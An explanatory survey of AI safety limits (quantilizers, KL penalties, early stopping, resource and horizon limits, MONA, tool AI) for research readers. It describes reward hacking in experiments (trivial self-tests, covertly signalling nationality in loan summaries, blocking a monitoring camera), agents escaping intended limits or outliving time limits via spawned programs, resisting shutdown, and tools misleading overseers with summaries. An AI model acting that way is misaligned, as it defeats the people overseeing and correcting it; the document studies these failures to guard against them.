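Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed what she called a quantilizer to settle which acceptable option a system takes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, which is a distribution over actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks those actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of what a person might do.

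Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can add. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and scales up what remains so that the probabilities again add to 1. An action it keeps therefore becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and an action it discards gets probability zero. (An action on the boundary may be partly kept.) So for every action,

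Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a in some kind of harm, where c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy

Nobody has to know what c is, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. MIRI adds that quantilizers perform best among strategies that keep harm within this bound.

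Whether the bound is reassuring depends on the base policy and the number of decisions. Suppose a person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one per decision. If its risk is at that limit and it makes 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A person making the same decisions would have about a 1% chance. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's chance falls to about 10%, but it also optimises less.

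These are worst cases, in which every disastrous action is among the highest-scoring. If the disastrous actions are spread evenly across high and low scores, the quantilizer is no more dangerous than the person. If they all have low scores, it is safer. Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence is a reason to expect some of them to have high scores.

The bound covers one choice at a time, which can be a problem when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a person would take each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The person would complete the sequence once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each action separately might take each with a probability of 1 in 10, completing the sequence once in 1,000 attempts. Each action becomes 100 times more likely, but the whole sequence becomes a million times more likely.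 MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A designer can apply the bound to whole plans by having the quantilizer choose once among complete sequences of actions, but it then needs a base policy for whole plans.

Quantilizers are better suited to preventing catastrophes that hardly any person would cause than to preventing harms that people already cause fairly often, which the bound may be too weak to rule out. Suppose that when the clinic's receptionist plans by hand, one day in fifty has no complicated patients. Those days have the most patients, so they rank highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that copies the receptionist would plan such a day one time in five. With q = 0.01 it would do so every day, just as the original program did.

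Quantilizers also partly address Armstrong's worry that building a maximiser may be an easy way to reach a threshold. Few people would build one in the course of an ordinary task, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do so either. This protection is weaker if the base policy covers AI engineers at work.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examined when the guarantee holds. It divided a system's true performance into the part its proxy measures and a hidden part. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and people's own behaviour loses k on average, a quantilizer loses at most k/q. The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be a large gain as well as a large loss. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. Their behaviour looks harmless on average. But if the harmful half scores higher on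 the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 drops all the benefits and keeps all the harms. If the hidden gains and losses have no limit, only copying people has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. A system that maximised the proxy leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, and they beat the maximisers on true performance in all three games. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory gives a guarantee. Carey's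 quantilizers were only approximate, because they learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games rather than from the full base policy.

Training a quantilizer on a larger scale is also difficult. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a contributor to its work on risk-averse AI called this an open problem. Developers of large language models use a softer limit on optimisation.

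### Penalties for departing from familiar behaviour

When developers train a language model with a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. They measure the departure as KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. If π(x) is the probability that the new system produces output x and π₀(x) is the probability under the base policy, then

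KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the new system has made each output. The formula averages this over the outputs the new system produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If an output had a 1 in 100 chance and the new system makes it certain, the formula gives ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Training then maximises the expected reward minus β × KL, where β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution, which multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a plain reply 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 3. The trained model flatters 23% of the time with β = 2, 45% with β = 1 and 86% with β = 0.5. A reply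 that was impossible before training stays impossible whatever its reward.

A KL limit resembles a quantilizer in that both restrict how far a system diverges from its base policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges by 4.6 nats, because it makes everything it keeps 100 times more likely. But the quantilizer limits the increase in probability for every action, whereas a KL limit restricts only an average. A system limited to 4.6 nats can use all of that divergence on one outcome. If that outcome is a disaster with a 1 in a million chance under the base policy, the system can raise the chance to about 38%, while the quantilizer can't raise it above 1 in 10,000.

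Kwa and colleagues proved that the problem becomes extreme when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the base policy the chance of a proxy score of at least r is 1/r², for r of 1 or more. The average score is then 2, and only one output in a trillion scores a million or higher. Now let a new system produce those outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. It has made them a billion times more likely, but it does so rarely that the KL divergence is only

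0.001 × ln(1,000,000,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

Outputs above a million have an average score of two million under this distribution, so the expected proxy score rises from 2 to about 2,000. If the enormous scores come from errors in the proxy, nobody benefits. The system could raise the expected score without limit by choosing rarer and higher-scoring outputs, while the divergence shrank towards zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. In their proof, people end up no better off than with the base policy, and the name refers to this loss of all the benefit of optimising. Whether people end up worse off depends on what the rare outputs do.

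They proved the reverse for light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, where relaxing the penalty keeps improving true quality without limit. They also looked for catastrophic outputs in practice by searching for text that Starling, an open reward model, would score unusually high. The best text they found was so improbable that a chatbot producing it 1% of the time would use up about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. They found no text that would give an enormous gain for few nats, as in the example, although they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

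Capping the reward would guarantee that catastrophic Goodhart doesn't occur, but a cap has a drawback when the true stakes are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### When the base policy is a prediction of people

So far the base policy has been something people can trust, but for a language model it is a prediction of what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weakens the limit in unfamiliar situations, where the limit matters most. A good predictor can rule out behaviour that no person would choose only where it has enough examples. In a new situation it has to give such behaviour some probability, and a system that maximises reward can seek out that behaviour and amplify it.

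Their proof uses an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as a theory of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts people well, there is an altered version with the added instruction "after the first event of type E, do whatever maximises reward". Both versions make the same predictions until E occurs, so no earlier evidence can separate them. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits to write, the predictor has to give the altered program at least 1/2^20, or about a millionth, of the weight it gives the original. A reward-maximising system can then wait for E and switch to the altered program's behaviour. The switch adds at most about 14 nats to the system's KL divergence from the predictor, however long it goes on maximising afterwards.

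More data helps surprisingly little. It can rule out a switch at any event that has already happened, but there is always some simplest event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows extremely slowly over time. Self-driving cars have a practical version of this problem, since they still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

To see whether anything similar happens with a real model, they trained a system to play a teacher in written conversations. The base policy was the language model Mixtral, which also wrote the student's replies. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1. With a KL limit of 20 nats per conversation, the system learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral 0.5 for each empty reply. Most of the KL divergence came from the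 first few silences, because Mixtral predicts more silence once a conversation has gone quiet. The system also switched to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it stayed silent only some of the time.

With a limit of 10 nats, a system can always do something that Mixtral would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers repeatedly ignores a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the system stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates. Another language model, asked to compare conversations, rated untrained Mixtral better than the 20-nat system 89% of the time.

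The harm here was a rude teacher, and the experiment confirms only part of the theory. The proof requires reward-maximising behaviour to be simple in general, but the experiment shows only that the system exploited one simple behaviour, silence. The idealised predictor is also impossible to build. Still, the 20-nat system was silent for a larger share of its turns in longer conversations with the same total budget. This gives developers a practical reason to watch the total divergence over a whole conversation or task rather than the average per word.

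Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It keeps several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is accurate, the base policy never overestimates how likely a person is to do something, so limiting the system's KL divergence from this policy is at least as strict as limiting its divergence from the person. Requests for help become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and a system tied this closely to people might never do much better than they do.

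Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, change the measure of divergence instead. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with true performance under the base policy, and they say a system is reward hacking if it optimises such a proxy and does worse than the base policy on true performance. In their traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive as usual, but a system that maximises it can make commutes longer than human drivers would.

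A KL penalty on actions can miss this kind of failure because one unusual action may lead to very different situations later. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy visits each situation. They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence, which adds up π(x)²/π₀(x) over all outcomes and subtracts 1. In the heavy-tailed example, the rare outputs alone add 0.001²/10⁻¹² = 1,000,000, so a change with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats would be penalised very heavily. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of only 99.

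This looks like an improvement on KL for preventing rare, extreme behaviour. But its standard is modest, because it compares the system with the base policy. If people already drive in a way that pollutes a neighbourhood, a system that does no worse than they do will pollute it too.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

Maier and colleagues recommended early stopping, which means ending the optimisation while the proxy still tracks what people want. How well developers of language models can judge when to stop is partly an empirical question.

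In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when language models are optimised against an imperfect measure of human judgement. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its ratings, optimised language models against these proxies, and compared the proxy and gold scores as optimisation went on. The gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern they named overoptimisation. It appeared both in reinforcement learning and in the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

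For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the gold score is

d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). The gain is largest when ln d = α/β − 1. From this it follows how much a developer loses by stopping at the wrong time, and the answer is the same for all positive values of the constants.

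| KL divergence when training stops | Share of the largest possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| A quarter of the best value | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| The best value | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |
| Ten times | −48% |

On this curve, a developer who misses the best point by a factor of two loses very little. Stopping too early is also safer than stopping too late. This suggests that, for everyday quality, developers need only a rough idea of where the breaking point is.

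They still need a way to get that rough idea. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, and it treats accurate scaling laws as a future goal. A developer with a new set of human ratings therefore can't calculate the best stopping point from the number of ratings. The alternative is to keep measuring true quality during training. Gao and colleagues could do this because they had a gold standard, but in real use developers have only more human ratings, which may miss the same things as the proxy. For example, if patients who never got an appointment don't fill in the clinic's survey, the clinic can't use a survey to decide when to stop.

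Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, they found that the same formula fitted well, although another simple curve fitted about as well. Smaller models and models with tight KL budgets relied more on superficial features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

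Kwa and colleagues find Gao and colleagues' result puzzling, because open reward models appear to have light-tailed errors, and if those errors were independent of quality, more optimisation should never hurt. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because a system that seeks out high error also picks up features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

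These curves all show the average quality of ordinary answers. A model at the top of its curve could still do something terrible once in ten million conversations, with hardly any effect on the average. Early stopping also depends on the system getting worse gradually. The clinic's program finds its best timetable in a single sort, so it has no halfway point to stop at.

### Whether modest systems would still seek power

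The limits so far are meant partly to prevent a catastrophe in which a system gains power over people. Earlier theorems showed that for most objectives, perfect maximisers tend to stay in operation and keep their options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that this tendency extends well beyond perfect maximisers, so making an optimiser imperfect or moderate does not necessarily remove it.

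Their condition is that a system is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its objective can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose a system faces ten possible outcomes: people switch it off in one, and it keeps running in different ways in the other nine. An objective gives these outcomes the scores 1 to 10 in some order. A maximiser lets people switch it off only if that outcome scores 10, which happens in a tenth of all possible orders. Now take a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes scoring 8 or more. Being switched off scores that high in three-tenths of the orders, and the satisficer then picks it a third of the time, so it also lets people switch it off one time in ten. Lowering the threshold doesn't change this probability, because there are still nine ways to keep running and only one way to stop.

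Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the result to decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, and discusses systems that learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Turner warns that highly retargetable training methods may one day produce systems that seek power over people. The theorem doesn't cover a system that takes the same action whatever its objective, such as one that always switches off when asked.

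This sense of "power-seeking" is so weak that it covers even random choice. A system that picks outcomes at random will usually stay on in the example, but it won't overcome any obstacle to do so. To cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to plan around people who were trying to stop it, and the counting argument doesn't measure whether it could. "Most objectives" also means most of all the possible ways to assign scores. Developers choose objectives that seem useful, test the results and discard systems that misbehave, so the share of dangerous objectives among all possible ones may be a poor guide to the share among those that people actually use. But developers can't inspect everything a trained system is aiming at, so they can't assume they have selected a safe objective just because they meant to.

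The result counts most against satisficers and bounded goals, which limit how high a score the system demands but not which outcomes it uses to reach that score. A quantilizer can avoid the problem if its base policy is good enough. In the ten-outcome example, if the base policy resists being switched off 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can resist at most 10% of the time, whatever scores its objective assigns. But if the base policy resists 1% of the time, the same quantilizer could resist every time.

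## Limits on time, computing power and reach

Another way to keep a system from gaining power over people is to limit the resources it can use and the actions it can take, whatever its objective. These limits have a practical advantage over a quantilizer, because an operator can cap a program's budget or stop it without understanding how it makes decisions.

### Five kinds of limit

Suppose a pension fund runs a program that trades shares, with profit as its objective. The fund could limit the program in five ways.

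| Limit | Example | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | A fixed number of calculations per trade | Schemes that take a long search to find | Harmful trades that are easy to find |
| Running time | The program stops when the market closes | Losses that build up for weeks while nobody looks | A large loss within minutes |
| Planning horizon | Only today's profit counts | Driving up a price now in order to sell next month | Any harmful trade that pays today |
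| Money or materials | A stake of $10,000 | A loss to the fund of more than $10,000 | Losses to other people |
| Permitted actions | Buying and selling ten named shares | Borrowing, sending messages, renting more computers | Harm from buying and selling those shares |

A limit on running time is different from a limit on computing power, because a thousand computers do as much work in one minute as one computer does in nearly 17 hours. How long a system runs also doesn't determine how far ahead it plans. A program that runs for one second can pick a plan for the next century, and a thermostat may run for twenty years while responding only to the current temperature.

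Limits on money and actions restrict damage directly, whereas a limit on computing, like Drexler's penalty, stops only plans that are hard to find. A computing limit also loosens as software becomes more efficient, since a program that is twice as efficient can compare twice as many plans within the same limit. The limits also depend on one another, since a stake of $10,000 doesn't cap the fund's loss if the program can borrow.

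Listing every action that an AI agent should be forbidden to take is hard. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) accept that forbidding specific actions is a sensible precaution in a well-understood setting such as a data centre, but they point out that there are usually many ways to do something in the real world. An agent forbidden to delete a file, for example, could still overwrite it with blanks.

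An early proposal to limit resources ran into the same difficulty. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a LessWrong thread about the Singularity Institute that was running by October 2010, a commenter observed that pursuing even a small goal can use up a great deal if an obstacle gets in the way. The commenter suggested limiting what an AI may use up on each task to 10 kilograms of matter and 10 megajoules of energy, with no human lives and nothing worth more than $1,000. But the commenter doubted that this would be enough, because the AI might use up something nobody had thought to list. The commenter added that corporations pose a similar problem, but at least they operate at human speed.

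The same comment describes a list of what a system may use, which is safer than a list of what it may not use because anything people forget to include is off limits. For example, a program that designs computer chips can adjust the width of a transistor but can't take over the factory's controls, because its builders never gave it that option. Such a list is practical for this program or for one that trades ten shares. It is much less practical for an agent that can send any message to anyone, because that one permitted action leads to countless others.

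### Effects that outlast the run

A limit on running time stops the program but not the consequences of what it has already done. A trading program may shut down when the market closes, but an order it placed at noon may stay open for three months. A program with one minute of computing time could design a bridge that people use for eighty years, and software that designs molecules can finish long before anyone makes one. An agent that has to stop after an hour could also get around the limit by starting a second program that has no end time.

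Operators can give some outputs an end date. The fund can cancel all open orders at the close, and the clinic's timetable lapses every evening, so a bad one does only a day's harm. Nobody can set an end date for a dangerous design once other people have copied it. A limit on running time therefore gives little protection against a catastrophe that needs only one piece of information, whether an agent or a tool produced it.

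### Small limits and large totals

Suppose a free service takes one minute a day from each of a billion users. Each user loses about six hours a year, which few people would notice, but together the users spend about 1,900 person-years on the service every day, or roughly 24 lifetimes of 80 years.

Whether this total is a harm depends on what people get for their minute. If the service saves each of them two minutes elsewhere, they each gain a minute overall. If, under the same one-minute limit, it shows them an advertisement they would rather have skipped, the time is a loss, though people disagree about whether a billion trivial losses amount to a serious one.

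Rare accidents are a clearer problem. Suppose one in ten million uses of an AI service leads to a serious injury, perhaps because the service gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Someone who used it once a day would be injured about once every 27,000 years on average. But with a billion uses a day, it would injure about 100 people daily.

Copies of a program can also make the same mistake at the same time. If 100,000 people each run the trading program with a stake of $10,000, the copies together control $1 billion. A small fall in one share's price could lead them all to sell at once and push the price down much further, even though each copy trades only its own stake.

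Drexler conceded in 2023 that pricing each task doesn't limit how many tasks people run. To limit the total, somebody has to count tasks across users. A company can do that for its own service, but a limit across competing companies would need a regulator or an agreement between them.

### When an agent gains from taking more

Bostrom argued informally that most goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when this is true.

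Their model divides the world into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and what it can do in each one depends on what it has allocated there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if it values all the region's possible states equally.

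Now consider one region, h, where people live. Let V₀ be the highest total the agent can reach in the other regions without taking resources from h, and let V₁ be a total it can reach there by taking them. Taking them has to pay for itself, as solar panels do when they collect more energy than it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to h, every optimal plan takes resources from it whenever

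V₁ > V₀

If the agent does care about h, let Δ be the difference in value between the best and worst states of h. Every optimal plan still takes resources from h whenever

V₁ > V₀ + Δ

In the proof, a plan that takes nothing from h gets at most V₀ plus the value of h in its best state. A plan that takes resources gets at least V₁ plus the value of h in its worst state, which is more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible. Suppose its own region is 0000 and the people's region is 0110. Without the people's bits, the agent's best plan is to burn two of its own and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it is indifferent to the people's region, it can burn all four of their bits and score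 4. If it instead values each 1 in their region at two points, it changes their region to 1111. In both cases the people lose the pattern they had.

When MIRI announced the paper, it said the model was not meant to be surprising. The model's conclusion depends heavily on the premise that taking the resources is possible and worthwhile. Benson-Tilsen and Soares defend this premise for a superintelligent agent by pointing out that every square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, which is the whole energy allowance in the forum proposal. They also expect such an agent to trade with people only as long as trade gains it more than force would. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* includes their result among theorems meant to formalise the idea that AI agents are likely to seek power.

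The premise can easily be false for a small task. For Drexler's translation program, V₁ is no higher than V₀, so the program doesn't need to take any resources. But another of the theorems shows that when taking resources has no downside for the agent, at least one optimal plan still takes them. A small penalty on resource use would rule that plan out.

The model assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can't predict when a less capable system would start acquiring resources. It also lets regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, which leaves out effects such as smoke drifting from one region into the next. The model therefore describes deliberate acquisition and is of little use for studying everyday side effects.

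If nothing the agent can do would open up the resources in h, it has no reason to go after them. In the example, it would stay at a score of 2, and the people would keep 0110. This follows from the theorem's conditions, although the paper doesn't prove it as a separate result. If the agent could get past a barrier and still gain overall, it would have a reason to do so.

### Whether the limit holds

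Limits differ in how much they rely on the system's cooperation. If the fund gives its trading program an account with $10,000 and no overdraft, the bank enforces the limit. If the fund only tells the program to spend no more than $10,000, the limit holds as long as the program follows that instruction.

Even limits that don't rely on cooperation can fail. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that AI agents under test had reached real systems outside their intended limits, and in August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the same. Because agents can try one action after another until something works, these cases aren't evidence about tools. They are still a good reason not to assume that a limit will hold just because an operator has set it.

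Operators can use several barriers in case one fails, but the benefit depends on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of three barriers. If the barriers fail independently, it gets past all three one time in a million. If one mistake in the network settings would disable all three, and that mistake has a 1 in 100 chance, the second and third barriers add almost no protection.

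### Training a system to look one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues provide some of the best experimental evidence in favour of limits, specifically limits on the planning horizon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward by the end of a task, so it can learn to take a step that brings little reward by itself but sets up a trick that brings more later. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking if no single step would be enough for the trick to work.

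Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It trains the system to choose each action for

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to follow a long plan, but only one whose steps look sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that the overseer doesn't see the point of, even if the overseer would never have recognised it as a trick.

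Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It received reward for correct tests and for passing them, but none for tests that covered the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA version wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

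In another setting, the same model assessed invented loan applications. It first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

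The ordinary version scored above 0.4 while almost never mentioning nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and to use the tone of the summary when it made the decision. An English applicant, for instance, got a more negative summary than a Welsh one with identical figures. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply lowered this version's score. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

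The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then detect the box and end the game. Each box in the hole earned a point, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents that looked only one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the intended task at all, but at some horizon they still did it well without blocking the camera.

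The researchers also trained neural networks on this game. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from their released data. Ordinary training produced cheating 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also corrected a network that had cheated every time at the start of training.

MONA's drawback is the loss of good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach a system such a move. But MONA doesn't limit a system to human performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA system earns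 at least as much reward as the expert. In the loan setting, MONA's lower score was no loss, because the extra points came from discrimination. Even so, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since people could probably still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step, such as a program that just lists the answers needed to pass its tests, or a chatbot reply that flatters the user. Developers therefore have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm. MONA doesn't guarantee protection against longer tricks either, because a system may by chance find a first step that is rewarded immediately.

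Approval also has to be based on a forecast, not on observed results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the system again learned to signal nationality. A recommender that optimises only for the next video has a similar weakness if the company keeps whichever version retains the most users.

Farquhar and colleagues published the work at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025, but there have been few independent checks so far. Heath reran only the simplest version of the grid game, which has no neural network. He also tested what happens when a trained model supplies the approval, since real developers won't have a perfect overseer. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity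 to cheat. He trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Nobody seems to have independently repeated the programming and loan experiments, which are the ones that used a language model.

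## Whether a system that only advises is safe, and whether it stays that way

MONA still produces a system that acts by itself, because the overseer approves its steps only during training. Under a stricter limit, the system only calculates and presents an answer, and a person decides what to do.

Karnofsky's case for systems that only advise started with the example of Google Maps. As he describes it in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the program scores several routes for distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky accepted that a tool could misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason for it to disguise the result, since it only calculates which option scores best and displays it.

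Karnofsky expected the same of a tool with general intelligence, because most software kept calculation separate from execution and programmers could leave out execution. Some critics objected that an AGI would have to collect data before it could score its options, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool works from a fixed set of data. If it needs more, its output can list what to collect and why, and people can hand over parts of that job gradually as they see each step work.

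Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, and Stuart Armstrong both replied in 2012. They agreed that a tool leaves the action to people, but doubted that this removes most of the danger.

### What the score rewards

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky examined a short program that Karnofsky had written to show how a tool AGI might work. The program interprets the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that this sketch leaves out how the tool would understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without trying them all, and explain a plan to a person.

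Users may have to take a system's advice on trust, because it is hard to explain the advice in a way they can check. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted.

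In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. The highest-scoring plan might be to kill everyone, since nobody would be left to suffer. An agent would carry out this plan but a tool would only list it, which Armstrong granted is a real advantage, because the builders could see the mistake and correct the objective. But a realistic plan would consist of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician and type a series of commands. People could judge it only from the tool's summary, so Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries is nearly the whole problem.

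Whether the summary is likely to mislead depends on what the tool scores. Suppose a town council asks a tool how to prevent road deaths, and the tool considers three things it could show the council.

| What the tool shows | Deaths prevented if the council does it | Chance that the council agrees | Expected deaths prevented by showing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing the centre to cars, described accurately | 10 | 10% | 1 |
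| New pedestrian crossings, described accurately | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Closing the centre to cars, described as a short trial | 10 | 60% | 6 |

If the tool scores a plan by the deaths it would prevent once carried out, closing the centre scores highest, and the misleading description scores no better than the accurate one. If the tool instead scores the effect of showing the plan to the council, the misleading description scores highest, even though nobody told the tool to deceive and its only objective is to prevent road deaths.

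Katja Grace drew this distinction in *Superintelligence 16*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. She argued that a tool can avoid the problem of deception if it searches for a plan that people could carry out rather than for words to say to them. People might still miss a plan's flaws, but the search would not have selected for plans that hide them.

Karnofsky's definition describes this safer kind of search, so his argument about trickery holds for tools that fit it. Armstrong's more alarming arguments mostly assume that the tool takes people's reactions into account. For example, he argued that a tool could not usefully propose killing people one at a time, because its users would become suspicious after the first few deaths and stop, and he inferred that it would propose only plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. But if the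 tool scores each plan as though people will complete it, their reluctance doesn't affect the score.

However, this safer score doesn't reward clarity, so the two descriptions of the closure in the table tie at ten. Builders therefore need a separate standard for descriptions, and simple standards can go badly wrong. Armstrong pointed out that if a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan that alters people's minds would qualify. Yudkowsky borrowed another example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the tool reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the report true.

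Chatbot developers often train their models on people's ratings of answers, so the score depends on the reader's reaction. Gwern notes that raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong, or that go beyond what the raters know. Such training favours convincing answers, whether or not they are accurate, even if the chatbot never plans to trick anyone. Karnofsky's premise that nothing in a tool rewards deception is therefore much more likely to hold for a route planner than for a chatbot.

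### Dangers inside the search

*Superintelligence* describes a danger that could arise before the tool shows anyone an answer. Programmers can specify what counts as success and leave the software to search for a solution. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom argued that sophisticated software might also plan the search itself, including what data to gather and how to use computing resources. The plan most likely to succeed might include acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt the search. The software would take these steps before it produced an answer, so leaving the final action to a person would not prevent them. Bostrom thought that in this case it would be better to build an agent deliberately, because programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine the result.

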